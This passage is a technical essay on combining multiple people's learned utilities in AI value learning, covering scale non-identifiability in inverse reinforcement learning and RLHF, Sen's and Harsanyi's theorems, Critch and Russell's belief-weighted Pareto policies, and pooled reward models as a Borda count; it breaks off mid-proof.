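# Combining several people's preferences in AI value learning when each utility has no fixed scale

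## Why a learned utility has no fixed zero or unit

Value learning is AI research on inferring what people want from evidence, such as their choices, task demonstrations or ratings of a machine's output, so that programmers don't have to write the goal down in full. Much of the early work assumed a single teacher, but most deployed systems act for many people at once, and those people disagree. A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns several principals' preferences into one choice or one *policy*, which is a rule, possibly random, for what the system does in each situation.

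The simplest aggregation rule scores every outcome for each principal, adds the scores and picks the outcome with the highest total. The problem is that the usual ways of learning preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of each principal's scores. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units. Either scale can be used to find the warmest room in a house, but the sum of a Celsius reading and a Fahrenheit reading is meaningless.

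### Preferences over lotteries

The theory behind the scores comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They considered a person who chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over a set of outcomes, and they required four things of that person's preferences:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
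- *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity.* If M lies between L and N in the person's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers L to M exactly when the expected value of u is higher under L than under M. Such a u is the person's *utility function*.

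The theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but there are always many. Take any positive number a and any number b, and form u′ = a·u + b, which is a *positive affine transformation* of u. Expected values follow the same formula:

E[u′(L)] = a·E[u(L)] + b

Suppose u′ = au + b, where a is positive. For any lotteries L and M, E[u′(L)] exceeds E[u′(M)] exactly when E[u(L)] exceeds E[u(M)]. This is because b cancels and multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. People with utilities u and u′ would therefore make the same choice between any two lotteries, so no experiment with lotteries can tell them apart.

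These are also the only changes that preserve the preferences. Suppose an outcome x lies somewhere between the person's worst outcome and the best. By continuity there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Every function that represents the preferences must then satisfy

u(x) = p·u(best) + (1 − p)·u(worst)

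The person's choices determine p but not u(best) or u(worst). Those two can be any numbers, as long as u(best) is larger, and once they are set, all the other utilities follow. Setting them is equivalent to choosing a and b.

For example, an AI assistant with two principals, Ana and Ben, must choose A, B or C. Ana values these options at 10, 7 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 4 and 10. Ana's 7 means that she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Ben's 4 means that he is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of C and a 60% chance of A. Ana's scores could just as well be 1, 0.7 and 0, or 130, 121 and 100.

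On all of these scales, Ana's step from C up to B is seven thirds the size of her step from B up to A. But the claim that her gain from getting A instead of B (3 points) is smaller than Ben's loss (4 points) does not hold on all of them. It is an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim that one principal's gain or level of utility is larger than another's, and the lottery choices neither support nor refute it.

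Ana's 70% reflects her attitude to risk as well as how much she likes B. If she simply dislikes gambling, the safe option gets a high number. So even for one person, choosing a zero and a unit would not turn a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility into a measure of how strongly that person feels.

### What the missing unit does to a sum

With the numbers as given, B has the highest total. Multiplying Ben's utility by a positive number leaves his preferences untouched and changes the result:

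| Ben's utility multiplied by | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | The sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 19 | 30 | C |
| 0.3 | 10 | 8.2 | 3 | A |

All three rows fit Ben's choices equally well. B wins only when the multiplier is between 0.75 and about 1.17, a fairly narrow range given that his choices allow any positive multiplier. Unanimity doesn't settle the matter either, because each option is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative is better for one principal and at least as good for the other. A designer who insists only on Pareto optimality could therefore still choose any of the three.

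Adding 20 to all of Ben's values adds 20 to every total, so it doesn't change which option has the highest sum. It can change the result under other rules. One such rule picks the option whose lower utility, Ana's or Ben's, is highest. With the original numbers, the lower utilities are 0, 4 and 0, so the rule picks B. When Ben's values become 20, 24 and 30, the lower utilities are 10, 7 and 0, so the rule picks A.

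Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise the same objection to adding up learned rewards: doubling one person's reward function may change the group's best policy, even though it leaves that person's own best policy unchanged. They conclude that aggregation methods that are unaffected by affine transformations are "strongly preferred". Weighting the sum only moves the problem to the choice of weights. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it does not determine the weights, and giving Ben's utility a weight of 3 has the same effect as tripling it.

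### Inferring rewards from behaviour

AI systems rarely question people about lotteries. One common alternative is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches somebody act and infers the goal behind the actions. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a *reward function*, which represents a principal's utility as a number at each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

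Behaviour often determines the reward less precisely than lottery choices would. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first formal treatment of the problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. They proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies, but the extra precision then comes from this heuristic and not from the person observed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch mention the extreme case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

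Suppose the assistant only sees Ana choose A when all three options are available. Utilities of 10, 7 and 0 for A, B and C fit that observation, but so do 10, 1 and 0, which are not an affine transformation of the first set. If the assistant adds the second set to Ben's original numbers, the totals are 10, 5 and 10, and B drops from first place to last.

People who are not perfectly consistent reveal more about their preferences, because how often they choose an option depends on how much better it is. Cao and colleagues model this with an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by a coefficient λ. Such an agent takes every action occasionally, but takes better actions more often. Cao and colleagues prove that even an observer who knows these frequencies exactly cannot determine the reward, and that many reward functions remain possible. Define a state's value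 as what the agent expects to collect from that state onwards, including the randomness bonus. For any assignment of values to states, some reward function yields both those values and the observed behaviour.

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The action frequencies in each state must add up to one, so each state gives only three independent facts, or 30 in total. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state. This happens because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and action frequencies from a single environment don't distinguish the two.

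Observing the same person in a second environment can separate them. Cao and colleagues recover the reward up to one additive constant when two agents share a reward function but differ in discount factor or in the consequences of their actions, provided the difference is rich enough to rule out a second solution to the resulting equations. This fixes the unit, but only because they take λ as known. They contrast their result with earlier work by Amin, Singh and colleagues, which has no randomness bonus and leaves both a scale and a shift undetermined even with many well-chosen environments.

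Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a wider catalogue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they ask which reward functions remain compatible with an infinite amount of it, and whether the differences between those functions matter for the intended use. Ambiguous data is good enough if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result. A missing zero and unit do no harm when finding one person's optimal policy, since every version of the utility has the same optimal policy. This is a large part of why researchers could work on single-person reward learning for years without worrying much about scale. But the best policy for the *sum* of two people's rewards can depend on which versions of their utilities are added, as the table for Ana and Ben shows.

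### Rewards that look different and rank policies alike

In a sequential task, the additive constant b can take a disguised form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that engineers add to speed up training. They take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

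γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. It may raise some rewards and lower others by quite different amounts, and yet the optimal policies stay the same.

This is because, along any path, the term γ·Φ(s′) from one step cancels the term −Φ(s′) from the next, which the discount factor multiplies by γ. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ of the starting state remains over an infinite path. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the start, 10 at a midpoint and 0 at the end state. A traveller who goes through the midpoint collects 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 on the first step and 0 − 10 = −10 on the second, for a discounted total of 4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −5. A traveller who goes straight to the end also collects 0 − 5 = −5.

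Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which is minus the average potential of the starting state, as long as the starting distribution stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the stronger claim, sometimes made, that a loop earns no shaping reward. It is enough that no policy can raise its total by looping, even though individual steps of the loop may carry positive amounts.

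Skalse and colleagues use this to extend the von Neumann–Morgenstern result to sequential tasks. If a learner knows a person's preferences over all lotteries of complete courses of events, those preferences determine the reward function up to multiplication by a positive number and shaping with a potential that is the same at every possible starting state, apart from the rewards for steps that can never occur. Scaling the rewards corresponds to multiplying by a, and shaping corresponds to adding b.

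Shaping Ben's reward adds the same constant to the group's total return under every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is chosen by a rule that sums returns. It may change the choice made by a rule that works on the reward table itself. In the traveller's example, shaping turned a table of zeros into one that runs from −10 to 4. If a designer tried to treat Ana and Ben equally by rescaling each reward table to run from 0 to 1, Ben's weight would depend on which of two equivalent tables the learner happened to return.

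Some methods leave more than the zero and unit undetermined. When a system infers rewards from how often a person takes each action in a fixed environment, reward can also be shifted between an action's possible results, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Nobody would notice this until the environment changed. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old, the expected rewards there can take any value. A system that learned two principals' rewards in one setting may therefore have no usable rewards for them in another, let alone comparable ones.

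### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot developers mostly rely on people's judgements of finished outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a function that scores every response to every prompt, so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

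The link between scores and choices is generally the *Bradley–Terry model*. In it, the chance that a person with utility u prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(x) − u(y))))

The formula gives 50% when the two utilities are equal and approaches 100% as u(x) increases relative to the other. The *noise parameter* β sets how fast the probability changes, and it is higher when answers are more consistent. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

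The formula uses only the difference u(x) − u(y), so it does not fix a zero for the utility. In RLHF, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and nothing to the rest would leave the fit unchanged. An answer that scores 2 on a medical question is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1 on a different prompt.

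Comparisons don't determine the unit either, because β and the utility difference appear in the model only as a product. Suppose β is 0.2 for Ben and the gap between C and B is 6 on his original scale, so the model predicts that he prefers C in about 77% of comparisons. If we triple his utilities and divide β by three, this prediction stays the same, as do those for every other pair of options. The engineers therefore can't detect the tripling that switched the group's choice from B to C, however many of Ben's answers they collect.

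In practice engineers write the loss without a separate β, which amounts to setting it to 1. The fitted scores then measure utility in units of the annotator's own noise. Now imagine that Ben cares exactly as much as before but answers more carefully, so that his β is 0.6. He prefers C to B about 97% of the time. If engineers fit one reward model to Ana, with a β of 0.2, and another to Ben, the careful Ben receives scores of 0, 2.4 and 6, against 2, 1.4 and 0 for Ana. The totals are 2, 3.8 and 6, and C wins. Ben has gained influence by being attentive. (If he were perfectly consistent the fitted gaps would grow without limit, unless something else in the training held them back.)

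This helps to explain the seemingly paradoxical finding by Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons contain more information about a reward function than noiseless ones. Noiseless answers reveal only the order of the options. With Bradley–Terry noise, the answers also reveal the sizes of the differences, and the unit too if β is known. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The weak point for aggregation is β, because assuming the same β for Ana and Ben is already an interpersonal comparison. The assumption is made for modelling convenience, and probably few people would recognise it as a moral judgement.

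The system cannot learn each person's β along with the utilities from the comparisons alone, because the comparisons determine only the product of β and the utility. A similar difficulty arises beyond the Bradley–Terry model. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any inference from behaviour to preferences needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and that a complete model of this for humans would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that degenerate solutions always exist when a learner infers the preferences and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, favouring whichever pair is simplest overall.

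The last stage of RLHF does not supply the unit either. Halpern and colleagues note that, with the usual drift penalty, the ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(tilt × score), where the tilt sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out. Tripling every score has the same effect as tripling the tilt, so engineers can correct for it by lowering the tilt. With one principal, this more or less solves the problem of the missing unit. With two, the tilt scales Ana's and Ben's scores together, so the exchange rate between them stays as the fitting set it. When engineers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model, they are already aggregating preferences.

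### Sen's impossibility theorem

One might hope for a cleverer rule than the sum, one that uses the learned utilities fully and ignores their arbitrary zeros and units. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) how little room there is. He built on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 about rankings. Arrow asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he proved that a few modest requirements leave only dictatorship. A natural reply is that rankings throw away too much, and that utilities would do better. Sen let the rule take utility functions as its input and asked for the following:

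- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of utility functions.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every principal prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of x against y depends only on the principals' utilities for x and for y.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no principal whose preference between two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
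- *Cardinal non-comparability.* Replacing each principal's utility u by a·u + b, with a separate positive a and a separate b for each principal, leaves the group's ranking as it was.

For a finite group of two or more principals and at least three options, no rule meets all five.

The core of the proof uses just two options, A and B. Suppose Ana's utilities for them are 10 and 7. A positive affine transformation can turn that pair into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and −4, or any other pair with the first number larger. Non-comparability means this change can't affect the group's ranking, and independence means that Ana's other utilities can't affect how the group ranks A against B. So the rule can use only the fact that Ana prefers A to B. The same is true for Ben and for every other pair of options. The rule therefore depends only on people's rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

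Ana's utility contains more information than a ranking because it puts B 70% of the way from C to A. Expressing that position takes a third option, but independence prevents the rule from using C when it compares A with B, so the information is lost.

Sen classified the kinds of comparison between people that a rule might use, and later economists extended the list. Each kind corresponds to a set of changes to the utilities that the rule must ignore. The smaller the set, the more a designer has to know about how people's utilities compare. The table lists the main options for a designer who will not give up the Pareto condition or accept a dictator.

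| Way out | What the designer must know or accept | Changes to the utilities that still make no difference | Rules it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable units | How many of Ben's points equal one of Ana's | One multiplier for everybody, a separate constant for each | Sums and averages |
| Comparable levels | Who is worse off, across people and options | One increasing transformation for everybody | Raising the position of the worst-off |
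| A meaningful zero | A reference outcome that counts as zero for each principal | A separate multiplier for each, no constants | Products of gains above zero |
| Letting the available options matter | That adding or removing an option may change how two others compare | A separate multiplier and a separate constant for each | Rescaling each utility over the options at hand |

The third row doesn't require knowing how Ben's unit relates to Ana's. If the zeros in the example are real reference points, the products of Ana's and Ben's utilities are 0 for A, 28 for B and 0 for C. Tripling Ben's numbers triples every product, so B still wins. However, the options must be limited to those that leave nobody below zero, because the product of two large losses is a large positive number.

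The approach in the fourth row gives up independence and keeps the other conditions. Suppose the designer rescales each principal's utility so that their worst available option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ana's values for A, B and C become 1, 0.7 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.4 and 1. B wins with a total of 1.1, against 1 each for A and C. If C then becomes unavailable, rescaling over A and B gives Ana values of 1 and 0 and Ben values of 0 and 1. The two options now tie, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about them.

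## Weighted sums whose weights the principals negotiate

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between Ana's units of utility and Ben's. Choice data can't determine that rate, but the principals could bargain over it. The main argument for using a sum rather than some other formula is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi wrote about a society and its members, but his theorem applies equally to an AI system and its principals. It has three premises:

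- *Rational principals.* Each principal's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- *A rational system.* The system's own preferences over the same lotteries meet them too.
- *Pareto.* If one lottery is at least as good as another for every principal, the system ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for somebody, the system prefers it.

It follows that the system's utility function U is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, plus a constant, and that the weights can all be positive:

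U = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + wₙ·uₙ + c

To see why, we can describe each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the principals. Option B, for example, gives Ana 7 and Ben 4. If two lotteries have the same list, every principal is indifferent between them, so the Pareto premise makes the system indifferent too. The system's expected utility therefore depends only on the list.

A mixture of two lotteries gives the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Each principal's expected utility for the mixture is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by those probabilities. The system also maximises expected utility, so the same is true of U. Because U is a function of the principals' expected utilities and preserves these averages, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The weights are positive because U must rise when one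 principal gains and no other loses.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* also derives the linear form, but from a weaker Pareto premise, strict unanimity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want on reflection.) Suppose everyone is indifferent between X and Y but the system prefers Y, and suppose everyone prefers some other option G to another option H. If X is mixed with a small chance of G, and Y with the same small chance of H, every principal prefers the mixture containing X, so the system must too, however small the chance. By continuity, the system then can't prefer Y to X.

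The premise about the system is probably the most contested. Suppose B is unavailable and the weights are equal. A and C both score 10, and so does a coin toss between them, so a weighted sum can never strictly prefer the toss. Many people would call the toss fairer. A commenter on the forum post gives a harsher case, in which one agent wants the universe full of paperclips and another wants it full of staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off than the fight has to prefer a coin toss to either certain outcome, which violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Another commenter suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI that serves only the winner. That gives both agents the expected utility they want, but the agents, not the AI, have then made the compromise.

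### What a negotiated weight means

Tripling a utility has the same effect as tripling its weight, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the utility it multiplies. If Ben's values are tripled to 0, 12 and 30, weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben produce the same rule as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the original scales. Their choices between lotteries give no basis for calling either pair of weights more equal than the other.

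The same point applies to "utility monsters", hypothetical beings who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum gives them everything. A reply under the forum post recommends multiplying the monster's utility by a small coefficient. This works, but the designer can't tell from lottery choices who needs the coefficient, since a monster may make exactly the same choices as an ordinary person whose utility is written in small units.

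Negotiation can avoid the scale problem if the principals bargain over results. Ana and Ben could agree on result B and let an engineer work out weights that produce it. Using different units for Ben's utility would change the weights but not the agreement. An agreement to split the weight fifty-fifty, however, would commit them to whatever scales the learning system returned. To make such a split meaningful, they would first need a normalisation, which is a fixed rule for choosing one of the equivalent versions of each utility function. Bargaining theory offers rules for picking the result, but applying them requires knowing what each principal gets if the talks fail.

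### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Sen objected that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Classical utilitarians add up welfare, or how well off people are, while Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. These numbers may differ from welfare even when both rank every risk-free outcome the same way.

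For example, suppose that Ana's welfare from A, B and C is 10, 4.9 and 0, but that her lottery choices give utilities of 10, 7 and 0 because she dislikes gambling. Suppose also that Ben's welfare matches his utility and that the two welfare scales are comparable. The welfare totals are then 10 for A, 8.9 for B and 10 for C, so B comes last, although it came first when the lottery utilities were summed.

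The economist John Weymark developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern only which lottery a person prefers, and any increasing transformation of expected utility represents those preferences just as well. Economists choose the expected-utility form for convenience. If they chose another, the same social ranking would no longer be represented by a plain weighted sum, so Weymark argued that the sum's linearity has no ethical significance. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out. However, he did not accept their proposal as a sufficient defence of Harsanyi.

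Philosophers and economists have defended Harsanyi in two different ways. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say that B was better for Ana than C, but their usage didn't settle whether B was 49% or 70% of the way from C to A. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle it, then asked whether utilitarianism was true when understood that way. On this view, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because there was no independent welfare scale for him to confuse with lottery utility.

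Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent notion of welfare. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of lottery utilities represents the extended ranking. This sum must rank riskless outcomes the same way total welfare does, so each is an increasing function of the other on those outcomes. If outcomes vary continuously and each person's welfare can change independently of everyone else's, this requires each person's welfare to be a positive affine transformation of their lottery utility. Any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfares.

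Much depends on the assumption that the ranking can be extended to lotteries. In the example where Ana's welfare from B is 4.9, the utilitarian ranks A and C equal and B below them. No weighted sum of the lottery utilities gives that ranking, because A and C tie only when the weights are equal, and then B ranks first. This utilitarian must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises when ranking lotteries. A critic who thinks that welfare and lottery utility differ would say that a utilitarian should do exactly that. Fleurbaey and Mongin's result shows that Harsanyi's reading is coherent, but I doubt it would persuade someone who starts from Sen's position.

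Neither defence gives the designer of an AI system the weights. Greaves sets aside comparisons between people, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say they do not derive equal weights.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's principals all assign the same probabilities to outcomes, but Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied principals whose probabilities differ. The result comes from an earlier paper by Andrew Critch alone, which his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in *New paper* (2017). Critch wanted to make shared AI systems more attractive to rival nations, so that those nations would be less likely to race to build separate ones.

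In the model, two principals choose a policy before the system starts work. Each has a utility function and a set of beliefs about how the environment behaves and what the system will observe. Each knows the other's beliefs, and they still disagree. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal, with each principal judging by their own beliefs at the start, if and only if there are non-negative starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the policy always chooses the action that maximises

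w₁·P₁(observations)·E₁[u₁] + w₂·P₂(observations)·E₂[u₂]

Here P₁(observations) is the probability that principal 1's original beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far, given its actions. E₁[u₁] is the utility that principal 1 would expect from the action after updating on the same observations. The terms for principal 2 are defined the same way. If the two share all their beliefs, the P terms are always equal and can be dropped, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights. Adding a constant to either utility makes no difference, and adjusting the starting weight can still compensate for a change of unit.

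(Zero weights need some care. If Ben's weight is zero and two policies tie for Ana, the formula may pick the one that is worse for Ben. The equivalence holds exactly if "Pareto optimal" means that no other policy is better for both principals, which is the definition in the 2018 follow-up.)

The proof uses an imaginary coin that decides whether the system is in a world that follows Ana's beliefs, where only her utility counts, or in the corresponding world for Ben. The system doesn't see the coin, and the probabilities of the two sides are the starting weights, w₁ and w₂. Its expected payoff is w₁ times Ana's expected utility plus w₂ times Ben's, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. A geometric argument shows that the Pareto optimal policies are those that maximise such a sum. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each world by the probability of those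 observations in that world, so the weights shift by the same factors.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. A robot that gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob offers each of them an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can give both of them 27, because the colour doesn't affect the weighted sum.

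Ana and Ben can make the same kind of bet. Suppose their assistant will see one of two signals that have no bearing on how good A, B and C are. With equal weights and no disagreement it picks B. But suppose Ana's beliefs gave the observed signal a probability of 0.9 and Ben's gave it 0.1. The weights, rescaled to add up to one, become 0.9 and 0.1:

| Option | Weighted total after the signal |
|---|---|
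| A | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
| B | 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7 |
| C | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

A now wins. If the other signal had appeared, the weights would have been reversed and C would have won. Before the signal appears, Ana and Ben each expect 9 from this policy, whereas B would give Ana 7 and Ben 4, so both would choose the bet.

Ana and Ben agree, however, only because at least one of them is mistaken about the probabilities. If the true probability of Ana's signal is p, the policy is worth 10p to her and 10(1 − p) to Ben. Ana does better than under B only if p is above 0.7, and Ben only if p is below 0.6. Greaves mentions a relevant argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. One commenter on the forum post similarly suggested that an AI apply the Pareto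 premise to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the system did. That would remove the bet, but it would also make a shared system somewhat less attractive to principals who trust their own forecasts.

Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee that both principals gain from betting. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, equal starting weights still produce A after Ana's signal and C after Ben's. Compared with choosing B, Ben's expected utility rises from 4 to 6, but Ana's falls from 7 to 6, so she should hold out for a higher starting weight.

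### Negotiable reinforcement learning

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) implemented the imaginary coin in FrozenLake, a simple grid world in which an agent walks to a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another goal and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of going astray.

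When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's goal, then turned towards principal 1's goal after eight moves. Principal 2 had given such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so by then principal 2's weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value relative to principal 1's. In a slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had given that a probability of zero, so principal 1's weight dropped to zero and could never recover. Under this rule, a principal who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong loses all influence over the system.

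Desai and colleagues also asked whether the losing side would want to quit the deal. At each point along the two routes, they estimated what the losing principal still expected to receive by running 100 simulations of the world that principal believed in. Principal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected far less. Principal 1 lost hope as soon as the agent slipped. One side can therefore later have a strong reason to break a deal that both welcomed at the start, and the theorem provides no way to enforce it.

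The experiments use only two principals and one grid. NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews in 2018. One reviewer thought that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else, and that principals may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely. Another objected to the name because the agent computes its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

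A principal can sometimes gain by cheating, although the same reviewer hoped that the method would discourage it, because a principal gains influence by predicting well. In the case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Ana could pretend to share Ben's beliefs. The weights would then stay equal, the assistant would pick B, and she would get 7 instead of an expected 6. Critch and Russell exclude this by assuming that the principals know each other's real beliefs.

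### The case for agreed norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system serving many people should aim to satisfy their combined preferences. They dispute the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, which they name as the usual technical argument for that aim. People may be unable to rank two careers or two ways of life, in which case their preferences are incomplete and no single utility function represents them. Comparing benefits across people is harder still, and needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

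Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that the collected data measures the right thing. An annotator who marks a response as less harmful is applying a standard, not reporting what would make their own life better. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of demeaning content, adding up their judgements will produce a system that harms the people demeaned by that content. They add that optimising for all of humanity would take an impossible amount of computation, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial.

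Their alternative is *contractualist*, meaning based on terms people could agree to. The people affected by each kind of AI system would negotiate norms for its role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for instance, and assistants would help their users without harming others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on such norms to be much easier than agreement on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where people don't actually agree, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system if this does little harm to others. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when the systems seriously harm outsiders, and hope that the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards.

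A defender of aggregation can accept much of this. The arguments about computation and political incentives concern one system planning for all of humanity. They have much less force against an assistant shared by Ana and Ben, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off. Weights that the principals negotiate are also a kind of agreement, so the complaint that a few powerful actors would decide how much everybody counts doesn't apply to them. This answer gets weaker as the number of people grows, because millions of users can't negotiate weights with one another.

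The defender can also use Harsanyi's theorem to test any proposed norm. Suppose Ana and Ben adopt a rule that gives A a 65% chance and C a 35% chance. Ana expects 6.5 and Ben expects 3.5, so both would rather have B. If their preferences are complete, a system that avoids all such mistakes and chooses consistently between lotteries will behave as if it had weights, even if nobody wrote them down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that real preferences are often incomplete and that rationality doesn't require this kind of consistency. That reply seems fair for choices between ways of life, but less convincing for the ordinary requests that make up most of an assistant's work.

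Norms also leave many choices open. A, B and C might all be legal, harmless and appropriate for an assistant, but Ana and Ben would still want different ones. The assistant then needs a way to choose among the permitted options. Ana and Ben could agree on a procedure, such as taking turns, or on a pair of weights.

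## One reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons

In ordinary RLHF, developers pool every annotator's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward model to them, as though one person had given all the answers. Nobody negotiates how much weight each annotator gets. When annotators disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise that follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

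### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

The rule carries the name of Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn opponents. Let μ(y) be the probability of drawing y as the opponent, and let P(x ≻ y) be the share of all annotators' answers that favour x over y. Then

Borda(x) = Σ μ(y)·P(x ≻ y)

where the sum runs over all options and a comparison of x with itself counts as a tie.

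Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted reward ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores, provided that data is unlimited and each response has its own freely adjustable score. Suppose engineers raise the score r(x) slightly and leave all the others alone. The fit improves if x wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and gets worse if x wins less often. At the best fit, the predicted and actual shares must therefore be equal for every option:

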